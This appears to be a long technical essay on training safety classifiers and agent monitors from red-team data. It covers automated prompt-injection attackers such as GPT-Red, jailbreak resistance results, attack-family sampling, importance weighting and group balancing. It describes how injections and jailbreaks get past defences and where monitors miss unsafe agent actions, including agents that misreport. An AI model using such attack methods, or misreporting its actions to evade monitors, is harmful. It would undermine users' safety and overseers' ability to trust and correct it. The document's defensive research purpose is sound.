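OpenAI gave GPT-Red many opponents to counter the narrowing that occurs against a single defender. If several defenders are each strong against different attacks, no single attack beats them all, and the attacker has to probe each one for its particular weakness. OpenAI also found that attackers trained without a learning opponent did worse against models they had not encountered before.

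This remedy takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI used about as much on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. These figures measure success, but OpenAI judged the variety of the attacks by inspection and did not report a measure of coverage.

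OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model became much more resistant. But GPT-Red also wrote most of the test attacks, as the table shows.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, placed in the user's own message | GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
| Injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | GPT-Red | 95.9% resisted, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
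| Fresh attacks on the contest scenarios | GPT-Red | Under 4% succeeded |
| Stronger attacks, tasks and a whole domain left out of training | GPT-Red | Between 50% and 89% resisted |
| Recorded attacks from the contest | People | All resisted, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |

The most demanding tests that used GPT-Red's attacks were those with material left out of training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also left out of training one dataset from each kind of task, and all tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted at least half of these attacks, so the training carried over to new tasks and stronger attacks. The tests do not show whether it also carried over to methods that GPT-Red never uses, because GPT-Red produced both halves.

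The human attacks are better evidence on that point, since people wrote them independently of GPT-Red. But the contestants wrote them against earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6, so perfect resistance to these recorded attacks is a weaker result than it sounds. OpenAI notes that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not consider.

The natural way to extend this method to a separate classifier would be to include several different classifiers among the defenders. *Chasing Moving Targets* cites a simpler version with one classifier, DuoGuard (2025), which trains an attack generator and a safety classifier together. The attacker in such a system is rewarded for fooling the classifier, so the search focuses on examples that are useful for training the classifier.

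### Filling known gaps

Developers can also look for gaps in a dataset and have examples written to fill them. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *StepSafe* for a classifier that monitors AI agents. The classifier reads each action before the agent carries it out and decides whether to continue, ask the user or stop. The researchers labelled unsafe runs by the rule the agent broke (12 categories), the mistake it made (10), the harm that resulted (10) and the source of the pressure to misbehave (8). They then counted the examples in each category.

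Of the 512 unsafe runs added, 184 were aimed at rare categories and 328 at categories in which the current monitor had missed violations or raised false alarms. Language models wrote these runs from start to finish, so no target model had to fail before an example could enter the data. This removes the filter that normally keeps only successful attacks. The 328 runs also focus on the monitor's mistakes, as active learning does, whereas ordinary red-teaming focuses on the target model's mistakes.

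Each unsafe run is paired with a harmless run that is identical up to the point of the violation, where one detail changes, such as a permission or the recipient of a message. Because the two runs share a general style, a monitor has to examine the action itself to tell them apart.

With the added runs, the share of unsafe runs in which the agent misreported something grew 7.9 times, and the share in which the pressure came from the agent's stored memory grew 2.7 times. Gu and colleagues report that the monitor trained with the added runs caught more violations and interrupted fewer harmless runs than one trained without them. The monitor trained without them appears to have had less training data overall, so part of the benefit may come from the larger amount of data. A fairer comparison would replace the added runs with the same number from common categories.

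The categories for environmental harm and for violations caused by defective rules remained almost empty. Both were in the taxonomy from the start, so listing a category does not guarantee that anyone will fill it. The same model, GPT-5.6, planned, wrote and checked the runs, so the checking step will probably not correct any mistake it makes about what a certain violation looks like.

### Starting from written rules

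Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers rely even less on past successes. They learn from examples that a language model writes from rules and known jailbreak techniques. The developers can choose how many examples to include for each combination of subject and technique, so a technique that failed against an earlier model can still appear as often as any other.

The evidence from human attackers is encouraging. Sharma and colleagues estimated that red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on an early version of their classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that drew detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later version's refusal rate on real traffic was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's, and it took about 24% more compute to run, but the researchers tested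 its resistance mainly with automated attacks.

Written rules also have gaps. A rule about a forbidden subject produces examples of that subject, but developers still have to think of the ways an attacker might hide it. The original system also checked the model's output separately from the conversation, so it could miss attacks whose replies look harmless out of context. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this in the successor by having the classifier read each reply together with the conversation. More examples would not have solved the problem, because the old output classifier never received the conversation.

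Generated attacks may also differ from real ones. A language model can write thousands of examples of a technique in a similar style, and a classifier may learn the style instead of the technique. Red-team attacks cover techniques unevenly, but they come from real attempts, so a collection built from rules still needs some of them, at least for testing. The developer can then compare the classifier's miss rates on generated and real attacks from the same family. A much higher miss rate on the real attacks would suggest that the generated ones are too uniform.

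### Where attack families differ from bandit arms

The basic bandit model assumes that the arms are given and that each has a fixed success rate, but neither is true of attack families. Suppose a team divides its random attempts equally among ten families, so that role-play gets 10% of them. If someone then splits role-play into five kinds, the list has 14 entries and role-play gets 36%. The floor now heavily favours role-play, even though the attacks haven't changed. A team can avoid this by dividing attempts among broad families first and then among the kinds within each one.

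A family's success rate also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI observed that simple attacks appeared early in self-play training, while some stronger and more complex kinds emerged only later. Fifty early attempts at a difficult family may all fail because the attacker is not yet good at it. A floor should therefore last for the whole campaign, and a low success rate should not count as proof that a family is harmless until a capable attacker has tried it.

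An attacker can also meet the 50-attempt minimum with 50 rewordings of one prompt, and a classifier will learn little more from all of them than from the first. The team needs to vary the underlying request and the way the method is carried out, or limit how many near-copies count towards the minimum.

Attack families that nobody has described are harder to reach, because neither a floor nor a grid reserves attempts for them. Automated attackers may not supply them either. *AgenticRed* (2026) used language models to design whole red-teaming systems and found that the designs tended to converge across generations, which it attributes to the models' training on published red-teaming research. Choosing at random from such a model's ideas still leaves out any idea the model would not produce.

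The team could partly address this by reserving some of the budget for outsiders to spend on any kind of attack, with a reward for attacks that fit no existing category. RETA's method for rating how fully known strategies explain a new one could help sort the results. A person would review attacks with low ratings and decide whether they belong to a new family or are just hard to read. The list of categories would grow over time, but the team still could not know when it was complete.

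Exploration also produces many failed attacks, which a dataset of only successes omits. A classifier that reads prompts can learn from them too, because a harmful request is harmful whether or not the target model complied.

Failures need checking before they are labelled. Some attacks fail because the target recognised them, but others fail because the attacker garbled the text or lost the harmful request while disguising it. Labelling this second group harmful would teach the classifier to flag nonsense. For a family of attacks that rarely succeeds, checking the failures may take more human time than running the attacks. A team with limited time can label a random sample of each family's failures, provided it records the sampling rate, which becomes part of each example's propensity.

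## Correcting for uneven sampling during training

A developer with a lopsided collection can make the rare attacks count for more in training. A classifier normally learns by minimising its average loss, where the loss on an example is high if the classifier gives it the wrong label or is unsure of the right one. In importance weighting, the developer multiplies each loss by a weight before averaging:

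weighted loss = (1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ,

where n is the number of examples, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and wᵢ is its weight. If family k makes up cₖ of the collected attacks and sₖ of the attacks in deployment, each of its examples gets the weight sₖ/cₖ. The family then contributes cₖ × (sₖ/cₖ) × Lₖ = sₖLₖ to the average, where Lₖ is its own average loss. It would contribute the same amount in a random sample of attacks from deployment.

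The table applies this to 1,000 attacks from the five-family example.

| Family | Collected attacks | Share in deployment | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 30% | 0.375 | 300 |
| 2 | 120 | 25% | 2.08 | 250 |
| 3 | 50 | 20% | 4 | 200 |
| 4 | 20 | 15% | 7.5 | 150 |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 100 |

The same weights turn the miss rate of 4.27% on the collected attacks into the 15.35% expected in deployment. But one attack from family 5 now counts as much as 27 from family 1, so a great deal depends on ten texts. A standard measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

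(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² ≈ n / Σ (sₖ²/cₖ).

The sum on the right is 3.56, so the 1,000 weighted attacks give about as precise an average as 281 attacks drawn at random from deployment.

Near-copies reduce the effective sample size further. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) adjusts for this in a pool of jailbreaks by replacing the denominator with Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ over all pairs, where ρᵢⱼ measures how much two jailbreaks overlap in their building blocks. If the ten attacks from family 5 were five rewordings each of two prompts, and nothing else in the collection overlapped, the effective sample size would drop from 281 to about 132.

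Weighting still cannot bring back a family with no examples, because cₖ is then zero and the weight sₖ/cₖ is undefined.

### Selection probabilities as weights

If software chose the examples and logged the probability of each choice, the weights can be calculated from those probabilities. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) describes a learner that receives unlabelled examples one at a time. It calculates a probability p for each example, requests the label with that probability, and weights the labelled example by 1/p. A labelled example that had a 10% chance of selection therefore counts ten times, to make up for the nine similar ones the learner will typically have skipped.

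The weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on all the examples, labelled or not. If p never falls below a fixed minimum, the learner eventually finds the best classifier of its type. Such a minimum would have prevented the error in Dasgupta and Hsu's example, where the learner never requested a label from the group it misclassified.

A low minimum can greatly increase the number of examples needed. The guarantee allows for up to 2/p² times as many examples as ordinary training, where p is the minimum, or 200 times as many if the minimum is 10%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also give a rule for choosing p that avoids this worst case. The learner keeps every classifier that still fits the labels reasonably well and sets p to the largest difference between their losses on the new example. It therefore rarely requests a label when these classifiers all agree.

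*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that this correction is exact because the algorithm knows the selection probabilities. A red team could use the method to decide which stored transcripts to label, but it does not help with attacks that nobody wrote.

Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data*, extended the theory to data from bandit algorithms. With independent random samples, choosing the model with the lowest average loss leads towards the best model of its type as the data grow. Bandit data can break this guarantee because the algorithm's choices depend on the circumstances of each trial and on earlier results. Dividing each loss by the probability of the choice restores the guarantee, but progress is slower if the algorithm explores less over time. If the chance of exploring on trial t shrinks as t^(−β),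 the model's excess loss after T trials shrinks roughly as

T^(−(1−β)/2),

as long as the set of candidate models is not too complex. The excess loss is the gap between the chosen model and the best one in the set.

| Chance of exploring on trial t | Chance on trial 10,000 | Data needed to cut the excess loss to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Unchanged | 100 times as much |
| t^(−1/3) | 4.6% | 1,000 times as much |
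| t^(−1/2) | 1% | 10,000 times as much |

An exploration floor keeps a red team in the first row. A purely greedy policy gets no guarantee at all.

Bibaut and colleagues tested the method on 51 classification data sets converted into bandit problems. An epsilon-greedy algorithm made 100,000 choices on each, exploring at the rate in the table's second row. Weighting clearly improved the predictions of two kinds of linear model but made little difference to decision trees. The researchers think this is because the linear models were too simple to match the true pattern. Weighting will therefore probably help a small filter more than a classifier built on a large language model.

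As with Hadad and colleagues' correction, the guarantee may fail if the attacker model learns during the campaign.

### When removing the bias makes a model worse

Farquhar and colleagues studied the more common form of active learning, in which a learner picks M examples to label from a pool of N. The plain average of the loss on those M examples is a biased estimate of the average loss on the whole pool, because the learner deliberately picks unusual or difficult examples. They looked at 15 highly cited papers that used active learning with neural networks on images. Only two mentioned this bias, and neither corrected it.

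Dividing each loss by its selection probability is not enough here. The learner never picks the same example twice, so each pick comes from a pool that lacks the earlier ones. Farquhar and colleagues offer two corrected estimators. The simpler one, PURE, gives the mth pick the weight

1/(N qₘ) + (M − m)/N,

where qₘ is the probability of that pick given the earlier ones. PURE is unbiased, but it gives early picks more weight than late ones even if the learner picks at random. The improved version, LURE, removes this quirk with the weight

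1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1).

Suppose the learner will label 100 examples from a pool of 1,000. If it chose the first example uniformly at random, each example would have a 0.1% probability of being picked, and the pick would have a weight of 1. LURE would instead give the first pick a weight of 0.19 if its probability were 1%, and 4.6 if its probability were 0.02%. All the weights move towards 1 as the learner labels more of the pool, because there is less selection left to correct.

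Both estimators removed the bias in experiments. For linear regression, training with them also produced better models, which came close to the best possible fit with only a few labels. But for a neural network with about 80,000 parameters trained to recognise handwritten digits, the correction slightly increased the loss on new images and reduced accuracy a little more. In several variations of the experiment, the corrected networks performed about as well as the uncorrected ones or slightly worse.

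Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to a second bias. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training loss too low. Active learning picks difficult examples, which makes the training loss too high. For the digit network, the two errors were of similar size and partly cancelled out, so the selection bias acted as a regulariser (it limited overfitting), and correcting it removed that benefit. The linear model hardly overfitted, so it only gained from the correction.

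This is a weak argument for leaving red-team data uncorrected, because red teams select attacks that are difficult for the target, not for the classifier. In the five-family example, the most common attacks are the easiest to classify, so the collected mix makes the loss look too low. Overfitting also makes the loss look too low, so the two errors add up instead of cancelling. The digit result would be more relevant to a red team that attacks the classifier itself.

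Farquhar and colleagues also say that correcting for selection bias matters less if the training data differ from the test data for other reasons, because that difference can be much larger than the bias. They recommend correction more strongly for testing, where overfitting is no longer a concern and correction has little downside.

### Weights that wear off

Weights may also have little lasting effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise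 paraphrases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the image experiments with consistent results.

A large network can eventually classify every training example correctly, with a loss close to zero on each, and giving an example ten times the weight still leaves its loss near zero. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) shows theoretically that long training with the usual loss functions moves a linear classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, provided that some boundary separates them completely. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, so counting one of them ten times does not move it.

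Developers seldom train for that long. Byrd and Lipton note that BERT fine-tuning usually takes three or four passes through the data, whereas with their most extreme weights the predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights will therefore probably affect a typical safety classifier, but how much depends on when training stops. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the weights' effect, while dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, did not. A developer who gives an example a weight of 10 can't assume that the classifier will treat it as ten examples.

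Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that importance weights lose their influence because of the loss function rather than the size of the network. The usual loss falls exponentially as a classifier becomes more confident, so the examples nearest the boundary soon account for almost all of it. A loss that falls more slowly, such as 1/z, where z is the margin, lets the weights keep their influence. In image experiments with weighted training, classifiers that used this loss were up to 9% more accurate than those that used the usual loss.

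The new loss worked best with larger weights than the standard ones. In the theory, balancing two classes with a 10:1 ratio takes a weight of about 10³, or 1,000. In the experiment with that ratio, Wang and colleagues chose the largest exponent that kept training stable, which gave a weight of 10^1.5, or about 32. The exponent is therefore an extra setting to tune, and they tested the method only on images.

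The fading of weights matters less than it may seem because, according to the theorem by Ge and colleagues, a model that can represent the true rule does not need weights to cope with an uneven mix. A large classifier's more serious problem is that it has only ten examples of family 5, and changing the weights or loss function does not add more.

### Repairs that need no propensities

Restoring failed attacks does add examples. At the attempt and failure rates given earlier for the five families, 1,000 successful attacks come from about 2,280 attempts. Family 5 accounts for ten of the successes and about 200 of the attempts. If the developer trains on every attempt, the weights range from 0.5 to 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 1,670, six times as large as before. The real gain would be smaller because some failures are garbled and need checking.

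Failed attacks can make up nearly all of a collection. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses data from Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, in which people attacked an email assistant. Only 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second succeeded completely. The study kept the rest and labelled each submission by the stages it reached, such as getting past the defence or making the assistant call a tool. These labels help separate an attack that nearly worked from one that never reached the assistant.

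Removing near-copies takes little work and doesn't require knowing how the attacks were chosen. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that more than 45% of the 520 entries in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, were near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95. Limiting near-copies stops a single prompt that has been reworded many times from dominating its attack family, but a family with 800 distinct attacks will still outnumber one with ten.

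Developers can balance the families directly if they have labelled each attack by family. They can discard examples from large families or show the classifier examples from small ones more often. A third method, worst-group training, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

minimise over classifiers: max over groups k of Lₖ.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods on several tasks. One task was to recognise toxic comments from online forums. The comments were divided into four groups by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned an identity, such as a religion.

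| Training method | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.3% |
| Equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, by discarding | 51.2% |
| Equal numbers from all four groups, by discarding | 71.8% |
| Equal numbers from all four groups, by resampling | 72.0% |
| Worst-group training | 69.9% |

The last three results are too close to rank. Idrissi and colleagues recommend starting with discarding, because it is faster and more stable in long training. That advice suits a data set whose smallest group has more than 12,000 comments, but cutting each of the five attack families to the size of the smallest would leave only 50 of the 1,000 attacks. Keeping at most 100 per family would leave 280 and raise family 5's share from 1% to 3.6%.

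Balancing only the two labels, harmful and harmless, can do damage, as the table's second row shows. One way this happens, according to LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, is that discarding examples at random from the larger class also shrinks any small group inside it. In a safety data set, that group could be the few harmless texts written in the style of an attack. When they instead showed the model the smaller class more often, accuracy on the worst group collapsed during long fine-tuning on toxic comments, probably because the model memorised the few repeated examples. They got better results on that task by discarding part of the larger class and then resampling what was left.

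Worst-group training also fails if the model memorises its data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest group had 1,521 of about 206,000 examples. When they trained the model until it fitted nearly all the training data, worst-group training reached 66.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. When they stopped early, it reached 77.7%, compared with 66.0%, but overall accuracy was slightly lower, at 81.4% compared with 82.8%.

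To allow for overfitting in small groups, Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√nₖ to each group's loss, where nₖ is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. In the five-family example, this term would be about nine times as large for family 5 as for family 1. It directs training towards the families whose examples the classifier is most likely to have memorised instead of learning the general pattern.

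### Harmless texts and the choice of stopping point

Changing the mix of attacks in these ways does not remove a shortcut that works for every attack family. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that adding one word or word fragment common in attacks to a harmless text raised refusals by 40–50%, in both hardened models and separate guard models. Matched control words had no such effect. Training on more attacks that contain the same word would strengthen its association with attacks, even if the mix were well balanced.

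Adding harmless examples that contain a trigger word would weaken the classifier's association between that word and attacks. *CAPTURE* (2025) describes small guard models trained on attacks together with harmless prompts containing known trigger words. A language model wrote the extra harmless prompts, including 339 for training, so the method needs neither sampling propensities nor attack-family labels. But these prompts may not represent the harmless texts that real users send. *PIDS-Bench* notes that an earlier test built around trigger words was published with a warning that it might understate false alarms on realistic prompts. *PIDS-Bench* also found no published remedy that had solved the problem of false alarms on harmless security-related prompts from public sources.

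The developer also has to decide which version of the classifier to keep, and the version with the best overall score can be the wrong choice. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning Meta's Prompt Guard 2 for three passes through a data set. Between the first pass and the third, the overall F1 score rose from 0.934 to 0.941, while the share of harmless Wikipedia texts that the classifier flagged rose from zero to 47%. Idrissi and colleagues similarly found that group labels matter most when choosing between trained models. Without them at that stage, accuracy on the worst group dropped by 10 to 24 percentage points on average, depending on the method. A developer who can label only part of a collection by attack family should therefore start with the part used to compare versions.

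### Unknown probabilities and changing attackers

There is no record of how likely human red-teamers were to try each attack, so the weights for their attacks have to come from counts of each attack family. These weights correct the mix of families, but not the skew within each family caused by filtering for successful attacks.

The weights are only slightly easier to estimate for language-model attackers. The model assigns a probability to each exact text it writes, but the weight depends on the probability of the whole attack family, which is a sum over an enormous number of possible texts. A developer could estimate that sum by running the attacker many times from the same saved version and counting how often each family appears. If the attacker learned during the campaign, the developer would have to repeat this for each saved version.

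The weight also depends on the family's share of attacks in deployment, which is also uncertain. The easiest way to estimate this share is from the messages that the current classifier flags, but these underrepresent the families it often misses. In the five-family example, family 5 makes up 10% of attacks in deployment but only 5.9% of flagged attacks, because the classifier misses half of them. A developer who relied on flagged messages would give family 5 a weight of 5.9 instead of 10, and so would undercorrect for the family the classifier misses most often.

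Even accurate shares can soon be out of date. Suppose half the attackers who use family 1 discover that family 5 works better and switch to it. Family 5's share rises to 25%, its correct weight becomes 25, and the unchanged classifier's overall miss rate rises from 15.35% to 22.55%. Reweighting the same 1,000 attacks for the new mix reduces the effective sample size from 281 to about 115. Retraining would then give attackers a reason to switch again.

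Worst-family training avoids this problem because it does not use deployment shares. It is suitable when attackers search for the family with the highest miss rate and concentrate their attacks there. But if one family consists of encoded texts that the classifier cannot read, its loss will stay the highest, and training will keep concentrating on it instead of on families where more training could help. The developer would do better to leave that family out of the objective and handle it another way, for example by decoding the text first or checking the target's reply.
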